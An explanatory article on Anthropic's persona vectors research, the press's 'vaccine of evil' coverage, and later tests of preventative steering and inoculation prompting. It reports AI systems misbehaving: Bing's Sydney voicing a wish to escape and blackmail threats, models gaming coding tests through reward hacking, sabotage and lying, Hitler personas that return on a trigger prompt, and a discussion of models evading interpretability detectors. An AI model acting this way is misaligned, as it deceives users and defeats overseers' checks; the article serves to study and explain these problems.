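# "Vaccinating AI with evil": how the press reported Anthropic's persona vectors research

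## What Anthropic's researchers did and reported in August 2025

Persona vectors are patterns of activity inside a language model that accompany character traits such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), a tendency to make things up, or malice. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published research on them on 1 August 2025. Its researchers showed how to find the pattern for a given trait, monitor it, and use it to influence what a model picks up in training. Reporters mostly wrote about one experiment, in which the researchers deliberately pushed a model towards "evil" while training it on bad data. The resulting model behaved better than one given the same training without the push. This account is based on Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), the company's post about the work, and not on the full paper.

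### Chatbots that change character

Anthropic's post opens with two cases in which a chatbot took on a character its developers had not intended. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began calling itself Sydney. Fortune (2023) reported that it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with him. By Anthropic's account it also made threats of blackmail. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic grouped these cases with less dramatic changes, such as a model starting to flatter its users or invent facts.

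The Grok episode fits poorly with what came later in the post. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quoted xAI's apology, which blamed an update that was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". The update brought in outdated code that left Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. If that explanation is right, training data did not turn Grok antisemitic, and a method that works during training would not have prevented the episode.

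Training can change a model's character too. The best-known example is called emergent misalignment, and it appears after fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, reproduced the effect and also produced it with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They asked a model fine-tuned only on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, and its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

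The effect is large, but even a badly affected model gives acceptable answers, or at least not clearly misaligned ones, most of the time. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using the same two models as Anthropic's researchers. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, asked it eight open-ended questions thirty times each, and had another language model grade the replies. Between 21 and 27 per cent of the replies counted as misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent after fine-tuning on harmless answers from the same fields.

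Fine-tuning a model on bad car advice can lead it to suggest robbing a bank. One leading explanation is that the model has already absorbed many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens one of them. In June 2025, about two months before Anthropic's post, Wang and colleagues reported evidence for this in GPT-4o. They found a direction in the model's internal activity, which they labelled a "toxic persona", that grew stronger after the bad training. Pushing the original model along that direction made it misbehave, and pushing a misaligned model the other way suppressed the misbehaviour. If a character trait does correspond to a direction, it should be possible to find the direction first and deliberately interfere with it.

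### Extracting a persona vector

Participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, which supports researchers from outside the company, led the project. The paper is by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey, who is a researcher at Anthropic. They worked on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, both of which anyone can download. The models have roughly seven and eight billion parameters, which was small even in 2025. The post describes no experiment on Claude.

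A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the model represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers. These numbers are its activations, and one can think of the whole list, usually written h, as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in that space. The researchers' software finds it automatically, in four steps:

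1. A person supplies the name of a trait, such as "evil", with a description of it in ordinary language.
2. The software generates prompts that call for opposite behaviours, so that some of them draw out the trait and others draw out its absence.
3. The model under study responds to both kinds of prompt, and the software records its activations as it does so.
4. The software averages the activations over the responses that show the trait, averages them over the responses that do not, and subtracts.

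In symbols, with v for the persona vector:

v = (average h over responses with the trait) − (average h over responses without it)

The subtraction matters because an average over evil responses also reflects features other than evil, such as the responses' language or sentence structure. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary of the research for engineers, explains that these features cancel because responses without the trait have them too.

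A later replication, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how much work the software saves. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write five pairs of opposed instructions and fifty questions for each trait. Their model then answered every question ten times under every instruction, producing 5,000 answers for a single vector. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers normally kept a pair of answers only if the one meant to show the trait scored at least 50 for it, the other scored below 50, and both were coherent. They took the activations from one layer, for instance layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The counts are specific to the replication, but the steps follow the order Anthropic described.

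Anthropic's researchers then checked that v affects the trait rather than only coinciding with it. They added it to the model's activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. With the "evil" vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts. With the sycophancy vector it flattered the user, and with the hallucination vector it made up information. Steering was not new. *VSPO* (2026) lists Activation Addition and Contrastive Activation Addition among the early methods that used vectors from contrasting prompts or examples to shift a model's output without retraining it. Anthropic stressed that its method was automated and in principle needed only a definition of a trait to produce a vector for it. The researchers concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and ran some experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

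In practice, "evil" here is a score for text. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), which follows the evaluation method of the August 2025 research, uses a language model to grade responses from 0 to 100 on whether they actively seek to harm, manipulate or cause suffering. An "evil" vector is the direction that separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. The procedure does not require the model to have a motive or a mood.

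Two uses of the vectors do not change the model. The researchers can monitor a model by measuring how strongly its activations point along v. They wrote system prompts (standing instructions to a model) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and found that the vector became active before the response began, so the measurement predicted how strongly the response would show the trait. They can also screen training data before using it, with an estimate called "projection difference". This compares the model's activations on the answers in a dataset with its activations on the answers it would have generated, and measures how far the difference points along v. To test the estimate, they sorted samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models, and fine-tuned models on high-value, low-value and random samples. High-value samples produced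 more of the trait than random ones, and low-value samples typically produced less. The pattern held even after another language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the flagged samples would not have worried a human reader. For example, requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination.

### Subtracting the trait afterwards, or adding it during training

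In the experiments behind the headlines, Anthropic's researchers tested whether a model could train on bad data without acquiring the bad trait. They tried two ways of using the vector v, and both can be written as a short formula. The steering coefficient α sets how strongly the vector acts.

Inference-time steering leaves the fine-tuning alone. The model learns whatever it learns from the bad data, and afterwards, each time it generates text, the software replaces its activations h with

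h − αv

Preventative steering works during the fine-tuning itself. While the model trains on the bad data, the software replaces h with

h + αv

and when training ends it takes the vector away. The finished model runs on its own activations, with nothing added or subtracted.

The preventative formula pushes the model towards the trait that the researchers want to avoid. Anthropic called the method "somewhat counterintuitive" and compared it loosely to a vaccine. It might work because of how fine-tuning changes a model. During fine-tuning, the model reads a training example and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that really comes next more probable. If the examples are full of malicious answers, shifting the activations towards malice in general is an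 efficient way to make those answers more probable, so the weights change to produce that shift. The change stays in the weights and affects later conversations about other subjects.

If the software has already supplied the shift, the model's predictions fit the malicious answers better from the start, which leaves less error for training to correct by changing the weights in that direction. In Anthropic's explanation, the researchers supply the model with the adjustment themselves, "relieving it of the pressure to do so". The weights never encoded the part of the shift that the vector supplied, so that part disappears when the vector is removed.

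Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts at 0 on a scale of "evil" and that bad training data push it up 3 units. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model sits at 3. If steering supplies 2 of those units during training, the weights learn only the remaining 1. The researchers then remove the steering vector, which leaves the finished model at 1. With inference-time steering, the model learns all 3 units, and whoever runs it has to subtract them every time it generates text.

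If steering supplies 4 units when fitting the data requires only 3, then by the same arithmetic the weights should learn −1. Something similar happens in real models. When the vector supplies more than the data require, Grant and colleagues write, "training pushes back against it". In other respects the number line is too simple. A real activation has thousands of components, a model can pick up a bad habit along directions that v does not cover, and training does not stop exactly at the best fit to the data. The example shows why adding a trait can reduce how much of it the model learns, but the size of the reduction has to be measured by experiment.

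### The experiments and their results

Inspired by emergent misalignment, the researchers generated a variety of datasets that induce evil, sycophancy and hallucination in a model trained on them. The post illustrates one called "Mistake GSM8K II", which consists of mathematics questions with wrong answers and is named after GSM8K, a well-known collection of school mathematics problems. Although the wrong answers are not malicious, training on this dataset led the model to give evil, sycophantic and hallucinated responses, which Anthropic called surprising.

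Training text can also be much more blatant. Grant and colleagues print a sample from the "evil" data in their own later experiments. In it, a user asks for psychological techniques to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the answer recommends constant gaslighting and cutting the person off from outside views. It is easier to see how a model could learn malice from this than from wrong arithmetic, and a person checking the data would catch it at once. The mathematics dataset is more worrying for a developer, because careless errors could sit in ordinary training data without anyone suspecting that they affect the model's character.

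Anthropic's researchers first tried inference-time steering. They reported that it was effective at reversing the changes but had "a side effect of making the model less intelligent". This did not surprise them, because they had seen similar side effects in earlier work on steering. They measured intelligence with MMLU, a common multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that subtracting the vector could lower the model's score.

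A plausible reason is that the subtraction applies to everything the model writes, including answers about chemistry or history in which the trait plays no part. The vector is also an average over many responses and is unlikely to contain only the trait, so subtracting it may remove something useful as well.

Preventative steering did better on this count. The researchers reported that it was effective at maintaining good behaviour in models trained on data that would otherwise have given them bad traits, and that it caused "little-to-no degradation in model capabilities, as measured by MMLU score". The vector is present only during training, when the weights can still adjust to it, so the model is tested without any steering. The lack of steering during testing probably explains much of the difference, though the post reports no separate test of this.

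The post describes its results more cautiously in some places than in others. According to the caption to its main chart, preventative steering limits shifts in a trait, which is a weaker claim than preventing them, and preserves general capabilities "better" than subtraction does. The running text gives no figures for either method, so a reader can learn from it that both reduced the traits and which did better on MMLU, but not how much of a trait was left.

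MMLU is also a narrow check. A stable score shows that a model still answers general-knowledge questions as well as before, but not whether it learned what was useful in the training data or still refuses dangerous requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, arguing that before their audit, the tests supporting preventative steering had measured only capability. Their results for inference-time steering are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because they steer the original model, whereas Anthropic's post describes subtracting the vector after fine-tuning.

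## How the vaccine comparison became the headline

The vaccine comparison came from one sentence in Anthropic's post, in which Anthropic wrote that preventative steering was "loosely analogous to giving the model a vaccine" and that "a dose of 'evil'" made a model "more resilient" to "evil" training data. In the next sentence, Anthropic explained the mechanism without mentioning immunity. The word "vaccine" appears nowhere else in the post, including the title, which doesn't contain "evil" either. The post also has separate sections on monitoring and data screening.

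Anthropic made the vaccine comparison to specialists as well as reporters. Its researchers kept it, including the word "loosely," in the summary they posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety.

### From the post to the headlines

MIT Technology Review and The Verge both interviewed Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors. The Verge ran Hayden Field's article under the headline *Anthropic studied what gives an AI system its 'personality' — and what makes it 'evil'*. Lindsey told her, "Think of it like a vaccine," which made him one of the first people to drop the qualifier "loosely" from the comparison. The remark comes late in the article. Field gave more room to how the traits arise, including Lindsey's example of a model that is trained on wrong answers to maths questions and then names Adolf Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

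Two technology outlets also kept the vaccine out of their headlines. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy and evil* uses "Vaccinating", in quotation marks, in a subheading and quotes the "loosely analogous" phrase below it. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic let you decode and direct an LLM's personality* is written for companies that fine-tune models on their own data. It refers to the comparison only once, saying that the method "vaccinates" a model, also in quotation marks.

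By 6 August, Business Insider had moved the comparison into a headline, *Giving AI a 'vaccine' of evil in training might make it better* (2025), which ended by attributing the idea to Anthropic. In a summary point below the headline, it also attributed to the company the claim that the method "works like a vaccine to build resilience".

PC Gamer treated the story as a joke. Its full headline puts the words "Deliberately giving AI 'a dose of evil' may make it less evil overall" on a ragged newspaper in the rubble of the robot apocalypse. The writer admitted that he hadn't read the whole study, which ran to 60 pages and by his count used the word "evil" 181 times. He relied on Anthropic's post and quoted the vaccine sentence in full.

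The week after the research came out, ZME Science reported in its headline that Anthropic was vaccinating "its AI" with "evil data". Of these six headlines, only Business Insider's and ZME Science's used the vaccine comparison, while five contained the word "evil". The comparison got attention partly because the AI was being vaccinated with something described as evil.

### Checking the articles against the post

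Anthropic's researchers used the method on two small models, not on Claude, and The Decoder, VentureBeat and ZME Science all named those models. But ZME Science's headline referred to "its AI", which most readers would take to mean Claude. Field and PC Gamer did not name the models, and a reader of an article about Anthropic that refers only to "the model" will probably also assume it means Claude.

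VentureBeat got the models right but added that Anthropic had suggested it would use the technique on future versions of Claude. The sentence it quoted as support says only that persona vectors give researchers "some handle" on where personalities come from, how they change and how to control them. The post does not announce any plans to use the technique on Claude, though Anthropic may well have had them.

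The most serious mistake in the headlines is "evil data," which swaps the vaccine and the disease. The researchers used the persona vector as the vaccine, to protect the model from bad data. In the experiment, fine-tuning on malicious text alone, which is what ZME Science's headline literally describes, made the model worse. The article under that headline correctly describes injecting the trait with a persona vector.

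Other outlets were vague on this point. The Decoder wrote of exposing a model to "a controlled dose of 'evil'", which could mean a vector or a selection of nasty text, though the previous sentence mentions persona vectors. PC Gamer described the idea as introducing AI to evil "in its formative stage". Qwen and Llama were past that stage, since their makers had already trained them to follow instructions. Anthropic is partly to blame for the vagueness, because its phrase "dose of 'evil'" does not specify what the dose consists of.

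Several articles explained that the added evil does not stay in the model. Lindsey told Field that the researchers give the model the problematic personalities during training and then "yank them away at deployment time", when people start to use it. ZME Science also reported the removal. Business Insider seems to have done so too, because Briefly's summary under the same headline mentions that Anthropic turns the "evil" off during deployment. The Decoder, VentureBeat and PC Gamer did not mention it, which is a bad omission because their readers could reasonably think that the released chatbot is still a little evil.

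In her own paraphrase, Field wrote that the researchers injected an evil vector and then deleted the "learned" personality, but they removed the vector, which the model had not learned. A learned personality would be in the weights, where nobody could simply delete it. "Yank" is also a strong word, since the researchers only stop adding the vector.

Most outlets' claims about how well the method works stayed close to Anthropic's phrase "more resilient". Business Insider wrote of helping AI "resist bad behavior", The Decoder wrote of making models "less susceptible", and PC Gamer, though joking, wrote only that the method "may make it less evil overall". The researchers made firmer claims, though their own chart caption was more cautious. Lindsey told Field that "we prevented it from learning to be evil", and in the abstract they posted on LessWrong, Anthropic's researchers described personality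 shifts as being "avoided in the first place".

ZME Science reported that preventative steering is, "according to the company", the best way to keep harmful traits out of a model. This goes further than Anthropic's post, which compares the technique only with inference-time steering, not with other methods such as discarding the bad data.

MIT Technology Review was the clearest about whether the method was ready to use. It reported that the technique was not ready for popular chatbots and quoted Lindsey on the possibility that the findings would change in larger models. Other outlets made it sound closer to a product. VentureBeat correctly noted that Anthropic had released code for computing the vectors, steering models and vetting datasets, and presented these as tools for application developers. That is fair for research code, although developers would still have to test it on their own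 models and data. ZME Science wrote that persona vectors would let a company "prove, quantitatively" to regulators that its model was not plotting world domination. Nothing in Anthropic's post supports this, and a model could behave dangerously while scoring low on the "evil" vector.

### How far a vaccine resembles preventative steering

The researchers' method does resemble vaccination. A vaccine deliberately introduces a controlled amount of something related to a disease, to prevent harm that would be harder to treat later. The researchers also add a chosen amount of a version of the trait they want to avoid, and their models lost less general knowledge from prevention than from treatment. The word "vaccine" quickly explains to readers why anyone would push a model towards evil on purpose.

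The vaccine comparison is a poor guide to the mechanism. A vaccine works because the immune system learns to recognise the pathogen and keeps some memory of it, so the protection lasts after the vaccine has gone. In preventative steering, the model learns less of the unwanted trait because the researchers supply it during training. Lindsey told Field that the data "peer-pressured" the model into adopting a bad personality, and that the researchers were handing it that personality "for free, so it doesn't have to learn them itself". To MIT Technology Review he spoke of giving the model "the evil part for free". Neither explanation includes anything like an immune response. A closer medical parallel would be long-term steroid treatment, in which the adrenal glands make less cortisol because the tablets already supply a similar hormone.

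The timing differs as well. People get a vaccine before they meet the disease, and it protects them for months or years. The persona vector has to be present while the model trains on the bad data. Anthropic's explanation gives no reason to expect any benefit if the researchers applied the vector a week earlier and then removed it. By the same reasoning, a model trained once with the vector should have little extra protection in a second round without it. Anthropic's post reports no test of either case.

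This makes "later on" misleading. Business Insider wrote that the dose would help AI resist bad behaviour "later on", and PC Gamer wrote that early contact with evil would keep it from ambushing the AI "later on". Both are reasonable conclusions from the word "vaccine". Anthropic's phrase "more resilient to encountering 'evil' training data" also suggests that the dose comes before the encounter. PC Gamer ended with the hope that AI "builds up a tolerance", and ZME Science compared the method to teaching a child with negative examples. Both comparisons imply that the model learns something from exposure to evil, but the method is meant to prevent that learning.

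Other researchers have done the reverse, deleting the directions for unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training so that the model does not learn to use them. Because this method involves no dose, its similar outcome is hard to reconcile with the idea that a dose builds up resistance.

Doctors mostly vaccinate healthy people, so a vaccine also has to be safe for someone who would never have caught the disease. A commenter on LessWrong raised the equivalent question, suspecting that preventative steering on ordinary data would be more likely to damage a model's abilities. One of Anthropic's researchers replied with a preliminary experiment. They had fine-tuned a model on correct medical advice while adding the "evil" vector with a steering coefficient of 3.0, which was enough to remove the evil entirely when they trained on a flawed dataset. The results on MMLU, the general-knowledge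 test, were:

| Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 72.4 |
| Fine-tuned on correct medical advice, no steering | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuned on correct medical advice, "evil" vector added | 72.3 |

Steering the model toward evil did no visible harm here, and the steered model kept more of its general knowledge than the unsteered one. The model still learned the medicine, and the rate of mistaken medical answers fell from 12 to 4 per cent with or without steering. The test used one dataset and was, in the researcher's words, "not super in-depth". The reply also left out the steered model's evil score, which would have been interesting because, with no evil in the training data, the weights might have moved in the opposite direction to the steering.

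### Whether the press treated the comparison fairly

Reporters did not invent the vaccine comparison, so it would be odd to blame them for using it. Anthropic published it to explain the research, and Lindsey repeated it in an interview without the qualifier "loosely". Business Insider's headline put "vaccine" in quotation marks, used "might" and credited the company. PC Gamer and ZME Science printed Anthropic's sentence with "loosely" in it.

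However, many people read only the headline, and no headline included the word "loosely" or mentioned that the research covered only a handful of traits and involved further training of two small, finished models. Headlines leave things out, and a reader who took from Business Insider's the vague idea that a bit of evil in training can help would not be far wrong. But that doesn't justify "its AI" and "evil data", which were not Anthropic's words and changed both which models were treated and what the treatment was.

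### Doubts about personas and about the method

Some of the coverage questioned the language of personality rather than the vaccine comparison. David Krueger, an AI researcher who was not involved in the work, cautioned in MIT Technology Review that "persona" can be a useful way to think about a model's behaviour without accurately describing what goes on inside it. Field told her readers more bluntly that AI "doesn't actually have a personality or character traits".

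Lindsey's account of the maths experiment shows why the caution is needed. He told Field that the model asks itself what kind of character would give wrong answers, guesses an evil one, and adopts that persona to explain the data to itself. This is a memorable statement of the hypothesis, but fine-tuning does not require the model to deliberate. The researchers were more guarded on LessWrong. They called it "unclear" why a vector taken from responses that already show a trait should predict what fine-tuning does, and suspected that a persona, once active, persists over many tokens. They also left open whether a natural set of basic personas exists and whether their method can reach every trait.

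On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a user called ctoth raised a more technical objection, asking whether preventative steering was a case of "the most forbidden technique". The phrase refers to using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to decide what to reward the model for in training. For example, a developer might have a detector that finds signs of deceit in a model's activations, and train the model to avoid triggering it. The model may then stop deceiving, or it may go on deceiving in a form the detector misses, in which case the developer won't know that the detector no longer works.

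In symbols, the dangerous version has the training procedure minimise something like

prediction error + λ × (strength of h along v)

where h and v are the activations and the persona vector, as before, and λ sets how heavily the procedure penalises the trait. The second term rewards the model for moving the trait somewhere that v does not point.

Another user, ec109685, replied that preventative steering has no second term in its training loss. The researchers find the vector v beforehand and keep it fixed, and training minimises only the ordinary prediction error. Training doesn't penalise the trait, so it doesn't push the model to encode the trait in a way that v fails to capture.

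The reply answers ctoth's objection as stated, but it does not guarantee that v will still be a good detector once training has changed the model. A third user, drewbeck, could imagine a model that scored low for sycophancy but still flattered people, which would require a new vector. Another user wondered about recomputing the vectors periodically during training. That might keep them accurate, but the reply to ctoth relies partly on the vector staying fixed.

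One participant, Turn_Trout, pointed out that nobody had empirically tested the concern about the forbidden technique, called it "a theoretical worry which may or may not be correct", and wanted experiments. A user named Vetch complained more broadly that steering covers up a deeper fault in how companies train their models. Vetch wrongly described the method as adding an "anti-evil vector", when it adds an evil one, and expected it to have unwanted side effects that a future paper would have to address.

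## What later tests found, September 2025 to November 2026

### Teaching a model new facts

In September 2025, two of the original researchers tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still learns facts from new training data when it is steered, which a stable MMLU score does not show. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 facts about events after Qwen's original training data ended, and turn each fact into 20 question-and-answer conversations for fine-tuning.

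The facts were meant to be true, but the researchers still expected them to encourage hallucination. To the model, a true statement about an event it has never read about looks much like an invented one. Training on a thousand such statements could teach it the facts, or it could teach it to assert things it doesn't know. Ordinary fine-tuning did both. The researchers then increased the strength of each steering method until the hallucination score fell back to its original level, about 20 out of 100, and checked how many of the new facts the model still got right:

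| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered at inference time | 37% |

Preventative steering was clearly the better of the two. It left the MMLU score intact, but that score did not show that the model had learned about a sixth less than it otherwise would have. The vaccine comparison is also awkward here because the data itself was not harmful. The model picked up the unwanted habit by learning true facts, and the vector suppressed some of that learning along with the habit.

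The same researchers also extended their earlier test on harmless medical data by adding a dataset of the model's own answers and a range of steering strengths. MMLU scores barely changed at any strength. The "evil" score, which their earlier reply on LessWrong did not include, started near zero and stayed there. In this respect the method does resemble a safe vaccine, at least as far as MMLU can show.

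Sycophancy and hallucination started somewhat above zero, and steering brought both down to about zero, although nothing in the training data raised them. So besides canceling the effect of bad examples, the vector can make a model less sycophantic than it was before training.

### Asking for the bad behaviour in words

In October 2025 two groups published a method that works like preventative steering but uses a written instruction instead of a vector. Both called it inoculation prompting, a name that Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer adds to the training examples an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes the model as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

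In their simplest example, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training changed the model's general behavior less. The researchers then trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". These models still wrote insecure code but showed far less of the broader malicious behavior that such training usually causes.

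Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on data that taught a model, among other things, to cheat on coding tests. They found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection afterwards, though the relationship was noisy. They also described preventative steering as a variant of their method that changes activations instead of prompts.

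The two methods are closely related, but preventative steering requires access to the model's activations during training. Inoculation prompting requires only the training text, which is why Tan and colleagues could use it on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. However, a developer can scale a vector by an exact amount, such as 1.25 times, which isn't possible with a written prompt.

Anthropic says it uses inoculation prompting in Claude's actual training, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The technique is meant to keep reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, from leading to worse behaviour. In Anthropic's experiments, telling the model that such hacks were allowed greatly reduced its malicious behaviour, while strict warnings against hacking increased it.

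This is not evidence that Anthropic trains Claude with persona vectors, though a reader could easily confuse them with inoculation prompting. The Decoder encouraged the confusion by tracing inoculation prompting to earlier Anthropic research on "small, controlled doses of malicious data". If The Decoder meant the persona vectors research, it repeated the "evil data" mistake from ZME Science's headline.

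### Behaviour that returns with the prompt

A model can pass the usual tests after inoculation prompting and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Conditional misalignment*, in one experiment using a dataset built to give GPT-4.1 a Hitler persona. The dataset contained 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, among 3,000 harmless examples. Each of the 90 questions came with an instruction to answer in an unusual format. When the researchers included that instruction and asked an ordinarily fine-tuned model its name, it said Hitler 31 per cent of the time.

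They then trained ten more models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared without the instruction. When the researchers put it back, the nine models called themselves Hitler in nearly 100 per cent of answers, so the training had not really made them immune. Some also called themselves Hitler after "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even after an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

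The result for general misbehaviour was much weaker. Models without inoculation gave misaligned answers 11 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for inoculated models and 13 per cent for inoculated models with the instruction restored. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, suppressed the Hitler persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues therefore present the Hitler result as one possible outcome of inoculation prompting and don't suggest it is the usual one.

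*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) also reports the phenomenon, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models trained on several kinds of bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 per cent with the instruction restored. The instruction openly asks for malice, so some of the increase may be plain obedience, but less direct prompts, such as one about risky advice, also brought back some of the behaviour.

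Kwon and colleagues also asked why some prompts bring the behaviour back and others don't. A prompt's wording did not reliably predict this. They got better predictions by comparing the model's activations just before it answered with its activations during training. The closer the two were, the more misaligned answers the model gave. On the smaller of their two models, the rank correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for a measure of the prompts' similarity in meaning.

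All these experiments tested inoculation by prompt, not by vector. If misbehaviour returns when a model's activations come close to those it had in training, a prompt that produces something like the "evil" vector might also bring it back in a steered model. The risk may be lower with vectors, though, because a user can't type one by accident as they might a phrase.

### Comparing prompts with vectors

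A research fellow and several supervisors compared the two methods directly in 2026. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, on mathematics conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always right, so the model could learn to agree with users whatever they said. They also trained Qwen3-32B on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, and a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral on examples of reward hacking. For the trivia and reward-hacking data, they added the "evil" vector.

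Steering with a vector and inoculation prompting both removed all the emergent misalignment that the researchers could measure. When the researchers then restored the inoculation prompt, the steered models misbehaved less than the inoculated ones in the mathematics and trivia experiments, and about as much in the reward-hacking experiment. On this evidence, a vector usually leaves less hidden behaviour than a prompt does, which would make it the better vaccine.

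Restoring the inoculation prompt, though, is a harder test for a model trained with it than for a steered model, which never saw the prompt in training. The equivalent test for a steered model is to add the vector again. The researchers also did this, and the steered models mostly stayed aligned. But it was a weak test, because the vector elicited little misalignment even from models trained without any protection.

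One reader raised a more basic objection to the misalignment tests, which used eight questions. Before either method was applied, only 2.6 per cent of answers were misaligned in the trivia experiment and 1.4 per cent in the reward-hacking one, so there was very little for either method to remove. Asking the same eight questions more often would not widen the test's coverage. The reader also pointed out that in the original work on emergent misalignment, the misalignment rate fell by about two thirds when the researchers moved from these eight questions to a broader set.

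A later experiment supports this objection. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reran the trivia test on Qwen3-32B with the same eight questions, and its inoculated model gave 3 misaligned answers out of 721. The paper concluded that so few misaligned answers, from one training run and eight questions, were not enough to tell whether its own improved method did any better. The comparison of prompts and vectors has the same problem wherever it relies on those questions, but its sycophancy result does not, because that experiment used a separate test of whether the model affirmed wrong answers.

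### How much "evil" is left

Grant and colleagues also compared the two methods, and their experiments give the clearest picture of how well preventative steering works against "evil" itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly malicious text while adding the "evil" vector at one layer. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Steering coefficient | "Evil" score after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 91.7 |
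| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

With milder data, a coefficient of 2 was enough to cut the score from 34.3 to 1.3. So the method can nearly prevent the trait if the data are mild or the steering is strong.

The steering strengths that nearly eliminated "evil" also largely stopped the model from learning something harmless. Grant and colleagues tested this by rewriting the malicious training answers in capital letters, a habit that a selective method should let the model learn. Without steering, the model learned it almost perfectly. At a coefficient of 2, only about half of its text was in capitals, and at 3 or more the steering largely blocked the habit. Steering against hallucination had similarly kept the Qwen model from learning some new facts.

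Protection also varied between models and traits. With settings chosen to make the two methods comparable, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 55.8 for "evil" after preventative steering and 0.9 after inoculation prompting. On the Qwen model, preventative steering lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. An "evil" vector gave some protection against sycophancy, but a sycophancy vector gave almost none against "evil".

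Measurements by Grant and colleagues also complicate Anthropic's explanation of the method, which is that the vector makes the bad data easier to predict and so leaves less for the weights to learn. The vector made the data easier to predict only when steering was weak. At a coefficient of 2, the "evil" vector worsened the model's predictions on malicious text about as much as a random vector of the same size did. Yet it cut the "evil" score by almost two thirds, while the random vector gave hardly any protection.

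They attribute this to training counteracting a vector that is too strong. The finished model's activations did point less towards "evil" than the original model's. This is closer to an immune response than anything in Anthropic's explanation, since the model itself changes in a way that opposes the trait. But the change might not survive further training on bad data without the vector.

The method also works on a model that is already evil. Grant and colleagues took a model they had already made evil and trained it on more malicious text with the vector added. It scored 61 points lower than a model given the same extra training without the vector. Inoculation with a rotating set of three prompts changed the score by less than one point, though a single fixed prompt did better on a more mildly affected model. Vaccines rarely cure people who are already ill, so the method does more here than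 the vaccine comparison suggests.

### Side effects on refusing harmful requests

A model fine-tuned to flatter users or make up facts may also become more willing to help with a crime. In November 2026, Tang and colleagues published an audit of preventative steering that checked for this. They steered against sycophancy and hallucination in the two models from the August 2025 research and in a larger one, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

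Fine-tuning on the bad data raised the traits from between 4 and 34 per cent in the original models to between 89 and 100 per cent. The strongest preventative steering, at a coefficient of 3, left this much:

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Nobody would call these models immune. Even the best result, for sycophancy on Llama, left more than a quarter of the scale.

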